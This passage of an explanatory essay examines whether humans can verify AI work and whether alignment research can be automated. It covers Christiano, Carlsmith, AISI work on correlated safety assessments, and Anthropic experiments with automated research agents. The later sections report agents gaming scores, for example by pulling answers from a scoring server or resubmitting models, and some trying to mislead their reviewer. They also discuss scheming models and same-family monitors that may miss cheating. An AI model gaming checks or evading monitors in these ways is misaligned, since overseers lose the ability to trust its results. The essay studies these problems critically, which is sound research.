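This would be a failure of alignment even if no AI system wanted power. (The second half of the essay covers systems that do seek influence.) It could also happen without a shortage of experts. Optimisation exploits differences between the measure and the goal, so the same experts, spending the same time, would notice less and less. If Christiano is right, training more checkers would help less than the economic model implies.

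Christiano is worried about bad results that look good, produced by systems that can act on their own. One objection is that people usually notice when a measure fails. George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints, once had a computer plan his diet, and he didn't follow its recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar. But that error was obvious, and the computer could only make suggestions.

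Sceptics also ask why measurement problems should matter more than AI's other weaknesses, such as poor performance where data is scarce. The best answer is that progress may remove those other weaknesses, but a system that pursues the wrong measure only moves further from the goal as it becomes more capable.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that a long, gradual decline would be stable. Shulman argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, such as manipulation by social media feeds. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control.

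Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano had accepted that the decline might be brief, with machines taking over perhaps a year after things went wrong. Christiano had explained that the essay focuses on the decline because it is the last period in which people could still act. Christiano also thought people were more likely than not to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's argument is a good reason to doubt decades of slow decline, but it depends on people being able to recognise a good repair when AI proposes one, an ability Christiano expects them to lose.

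### Remedies

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's research, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology." But the paper's own remedies are based on the assumption that this time can change. They aim to make firms willing to pay for more checking, shorten the wait for a verdict, and give people more experience.

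Liability gives a firm a reason to check. In the earlier example, a firm that had to pay the full 1,000 for each bad piece would gain 5,000 from checks that cost 2,000, so it would make them. However, liability only helps if the firm can tell that something is wrong. One of the paper's examples is Zillow, an American property company whose pricing model overvalued houses that the company was buying. Zillow bore the losses itself, which didn't prevent the mistake but probably helped to end the buying in 2021. Lawyers were also already responsible for what they filed, yet some have kept submitting invented citations since the 2023 fine. Nobody knows how many more there would be if lawyers faced no penalty.

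Insurers could reward careful firms with lower premiums. To set those premiums, they need records of how often AI systems fail and how much damage those failures cause. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want governments to require standard incident reports and records that auditors can inspect. They concede that private insurers may not be able to cover the worst harms from very advanced AI.

Audits could support a limit on how much machine work a firm may use:

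maximum machine work = permitted bad work / ((1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share))

If alignment is 0.95 and the limit is 20 undetected bad pieces, a firm that verifies 60% of its work may use up to 1,000 pieces, and one that verifies 80% may use up to 2,000. This gives firms a reason to invest in checking. But a regulator would have to know the level of alignment, which people can't measure in the runaway risk zone. A firm could also claim a higher verified share by using an AI checker that approves almost everything.

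Public test data and registries of past failures would save firms from repeating one another's mistakes. Because the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was public, outsiders could find its flawed tests, but models also learned its answers. A public body would therefore do better to publish what went wrong in past failures and keep some of its tests secret.

Catalini, Hui and Wu also recommend cryptographic records, including blockchains, to show which system did a piece of work and who approved it. Catalini's support for this technology is unsurprising, since he founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab and helped create Diem, a planned digital currency, according to MIT Sloan. Such records can prove that nobody has altered a contract's history since it was signed, but they can't prove that the contract is good.

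The paper proposes replacing lost junior work with "flight simulators for work", in which beginners practise on realistic cases. Governments already subsidise training in aviation and medicine, where mistakes can kill. The paper acknowledges that simulation can bring people only to the limit of current knowledge, because AI could learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. It reports no trial of this or its other remedies. A firm could test the simulators by giving half its new staff simulated cases with planted errors and comparing how many real errors each group catches a year later.

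## Can alignment research be automated if its results are hard to check?

Developers already use AI to do AI research. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks, and alignment research tries to make them behave as people intend. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster but alignment research only twice as fast, a single year would bring ten years of capabilities progress at the old pace, but only two years of alignment progress.

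Few people know how to do alignment research, and training more takes years, so many researchers want AI to do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people only need an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which can then help them work out how to control systems far more capable than they are. But people would have to be able to tell whether the AI's research was any good.

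### When the best test is too dangerous

Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that the difficulty lies in getting feedback. Researchers learn by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, but the most informative test is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show how a patient would respond.

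Capabilities research has tests that are both fairly informative and fairly safe. A developer can train a model in a new way and see whether it scores higher on benchmarks or earns more money. It may be hard to say in advance whether a research idea is good, but the benchmarks eventually give some indication. (Griffin doesn't claim that building more capable AI is safe, only that collecting this feedback is.)

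The most informative test of alignment would be to give a very powerful system the chance to do great harm and see whether it did. If it did, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. The safe alternatives are to study weaker models, invent scenarios, or ask people whether the research looks right, but each could give a misleading answer. Alignment research is therefore hard to check mostly because of the harm a real test could cause, and faster reviewers can't reduce that risk.

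Carlsmith takes some comfort in capabilities research needing judgement too. Somebody has to decide which experiments to run, and an assistant that flatters its users could encourage a developer to pursue a bad plan. If AI's poor judgement holds back both fields, capabilities research is less likely to get far ahead of alignment research. Companies that want AI to discover medicines or design products also have good reason to improve its judgement.

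But developers can see when capabilities research has gone wrong and try again, because a bad plan wastes a training run and produces a disappointing model. Similarly, even someone who knows nothing about business can judge an AI system's business strategy by looking at the accounts a year later. An alignment mistake, however, may stay hidden until the system is powerful enough to do serious damage. Carlsmith accepts this difference, and adds that developers may automate capabilities research before anyone has solved the problem of judgement in other sciences.

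The difference matters most for failures that appear only in very capable systems. When today's models flatter users or cheat on tests, developers can find the fault and retrain the model, much as they would if it made arithmetic errors.

### Judging the research or the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if it came from a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Most judgements combine both kinds of evaluation. For example, someone reading a physics textbook may check a few equations and otherwise rely on its authors' reputation.

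Alignment researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but with an AI system they have to gather evidence of this themselves. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, and good results would give them some reason to trust it on level 3. But a model that has learned to satisfy the graders may get the same marks on levels 1 and 2 as one that has learned to solve the problems. A model could also behave well only when it detects that people can check its answers.

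People can rely on reading the work itself more for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research whose success can be measured with a number, and fairly optimistic about ordinary experimental science. He is most concerned about conceptual research, such as an argument about how future systems might fail that no experiment can yet test. People can only think and argue about it, and the long-running disputes in philosophy suggest that this is an unreliable way to reach agreement.

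Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods for judging the rest. For instance, automated researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which forms of AI assistance help people find them.

However, experimental work also needs conceptual judgement. One experiment may find that nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal in 10 milliseconds, and another that they do so in 1 millisecond. Both results could hold up whenever they are repeated, because the second experiment actually measures how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Somebody has to notice that the experiments measure different things, and if an AI reviewer reports that nothing has been missed, that report gives a person little to check.

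### How good reports can add up to a bad conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They imagine each generation of AI helping to study the next. The research ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

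Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model's alignment directly, so they study proxies, such as its score on an honesty test.
2. Deciding what a proxy shows about the model is a fuzzy task. It has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree.
3. Many fuzzy tasks in alignment research are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the result is systematically wrong.
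4. Training AI researchers on human approval therefore leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss.
5. The developer therefore gets a convincing assessment that may be badly wrong, and acts on it.

Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues share. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually changed their minds, and the delay harmed nobody. In alignment, researchers may discover a shared mistake only after deploying the model, when it could cause harm.

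Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than people's. An AI doing research might save a secret test of a model's honesty as "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A person probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. AI can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of its arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

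A safety assessment can be wrong even if every report behind it is right about its own evidence. Imagine ten reports, each of which favours safety by 3 to 1, meaning that its result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds multiply:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

If ten independent reports each favour safety by 3 to 1, together they favour it by about 59,000 to 1. If all ten rest on the same evidence, together they still favour it by only 3 to 1.

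Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe one passes a third of the time, so each pass again gives 3 to 1. But part of that third comes from a 10% chance that the unsafe model can recognise and pass every test of this type. An unsafe model then passes all ten tests about 10% of the time, so ten passes give odds of only 10 to 1, and another thousand tests of the same type wouldn't raise the odds above that.

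| What the ten reports have in common | Odds in favour of safety | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| A 10% chance that an unsafe model can pass every test | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| All their evidence | 3 to 1 | 25% |

Some connections between reports are easy to see, such as a shared technique. Others involve an assumption that nobody has written down. Comparing the reports in pairs won't find every connection. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records the first result, the second result and whether they match, any two of these records are independent, but together they determine the third.

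An assessor could rely on just a few of the best reports, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues say debate doesn't solve this problem, because it breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Engineers who assess other dangerous systems sometimes draw networks of these dependencies, which helps with the ones they know about.

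Bowkis and colleagues show how an assessment could go wrong but leave open how often it would. They don't measure how strongly real alignment research is correlated, and few experts would simply multiply the odds from ten similar reports.

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has tried automating alignment research on problems where success can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's imperfect labels. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the strong model did as well as one trained on correct labels.

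Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each had a separate workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. They shared findings and code, and could send predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers let them choose their own experiments because earlier trials had gone worse with a prescribed sequence of steps.

Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, or $22 an hour.

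The agents cost much less per hour than the two people, but may not have cost less overall. If the people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time cost $16,800. The people also limited themselves to existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents tried to game the score in several ways:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and chose that answer.
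- On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which language model had written each program, since some models were right more often than others.
- Some repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Some extracted right answers from the scoring server. An agent would change a single prediction and resubmit, and if the score rose, the new answer was right.

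None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. But even without cheating, unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on new data.

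Tests on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned methods scored about half as much. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. According to the full report, this method had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tried at this scale. One unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't carry over, and Wen and colleagues suspect their own set-up was at fault.

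Anthropic says the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because a single number measured success. People could also still follow what the agents had done. At least for these methods, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

A second experiment, from August, covered more kinds of bad behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten that have public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), reward hacking and helping with disguised harmful requests.

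For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. It could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before each run to enforce these rules.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its score is

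(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

An ordinary average would give 0.57. If the third benchmark didn't improve at all, the score would be zero, so agents had to improve every benchmark and couldn't succeed by exploiting just one.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks that the agents never saw, one for each failure. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a model rates the response, the trained models did better on almost every failure. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so a varied set of checks seems worth the extra effort.

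The check for side effects was less strict. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of about 11 points could pass. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if the training had no effect, ten independent results would all fall only about once in a thousand times. The true chance is higher because the runs shared test questions and some shared a starting model. Even so, the pattern suggests that the safer models had become worse at doing what users asked.

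### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented. The participants submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with typical human ones, and the best human proposal came much closer. It used the same central idea as the best agent's method, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

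The study's main weakness, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human experts couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure. Making many attempts also inflates the best score. If 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, and measurement errors typically shifted a score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 63%. The comparison shows that a cheap, persistent search can beat a single expert guess, but not how the agents would compare with experts who could experiment for as long.

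In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs where agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. In April, though, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a lot. The later agents used a stronger model and began with a survey of published research, which may have replaced some of that guidance.

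Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score with only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to address more than these ten failures. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

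### Who checked the agents?

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, fewer than one might expect after April. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one category. None of the 39 became a winning method.

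The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same things as the agents. It could read their reasoning, where they often described the cheating openly. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, but warns that future models may be less open about cheating.

Claude models also ran the Petri audits and judged the results, so the agents, their monitor and their examiner all came from one family of models. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of connection. The agents' ideas were similar too. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods relied on one published technique, and in April, agents without separate starting points soon settled on the same few ideas. 150 attempts built on one idea provide much less evidence than 150 independent attempts would, though the similarity doesn't prove that the agents made the same mistakes.

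### How much of alignment can be measured?

Jan Leike, who is now at Anthropic and co-wrote the April study, thinks researchers can make much of alignment measurable. His *Alignment is not solved* (2025) lists areas that already have measures, including weak-to-strong generalisation, the behaviour of released models, and methods for containing models that might misbehave. For other areas, researchers could write a rubric, have AI work to improve its score, and fix the rubric whenever the AI finds a way to cheat.

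Leike adds that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of an alignment researcher's time. If they take 5% of it and AI does everything else instantly, one person could complete 20 times as many projects. That person would then spend all day making these decisions, and any mistake in judgement would affect 20 times as much work.

A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* objects that these decisions aren't a separate 5%. An agent writing ordinary research code decides what to plot, which results look odd and what to mention in the report, and nobody can realistically check every choice. Leike replies that most of these choices don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time. This seems reasonable as long as people can tell which results are important.

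The less optimistic reading is that AI has automated only the part of alignment research that people already knew how to measure. Before the agents began, people had already identified each of the ten failures, built benchmarks for it and inspected examples. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which they could readily verify that the misbehaving models were misaligned. Leike reports little progress on difficult fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

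Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark for agents to improve on. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each test would take much longer. With five agents and three days per test, 150 attempts would take 90 days instead of two. Alignment would still improve, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

The experiments fit both readings. They are good evidence that once people have described a failure and built varied tests for it, AI can find ways to reduce it at little cost. This is useful because many failures in today's models are of this kind. The experiments give no direct evidence on whether AI can discover an unknown failure or judge how much a set of tests reveals about a more powerful model.

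A better test would have agents improve a model using only the benchmarks available at some past date. Researchers would then check the model for failures that were discovered later. If the agents' methods also reduced those failures, work on measurable problems would have helped with problems that nobody had yet measured. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations. Past generations would supply the right answers, but only for failures that somebody eventually noticed.
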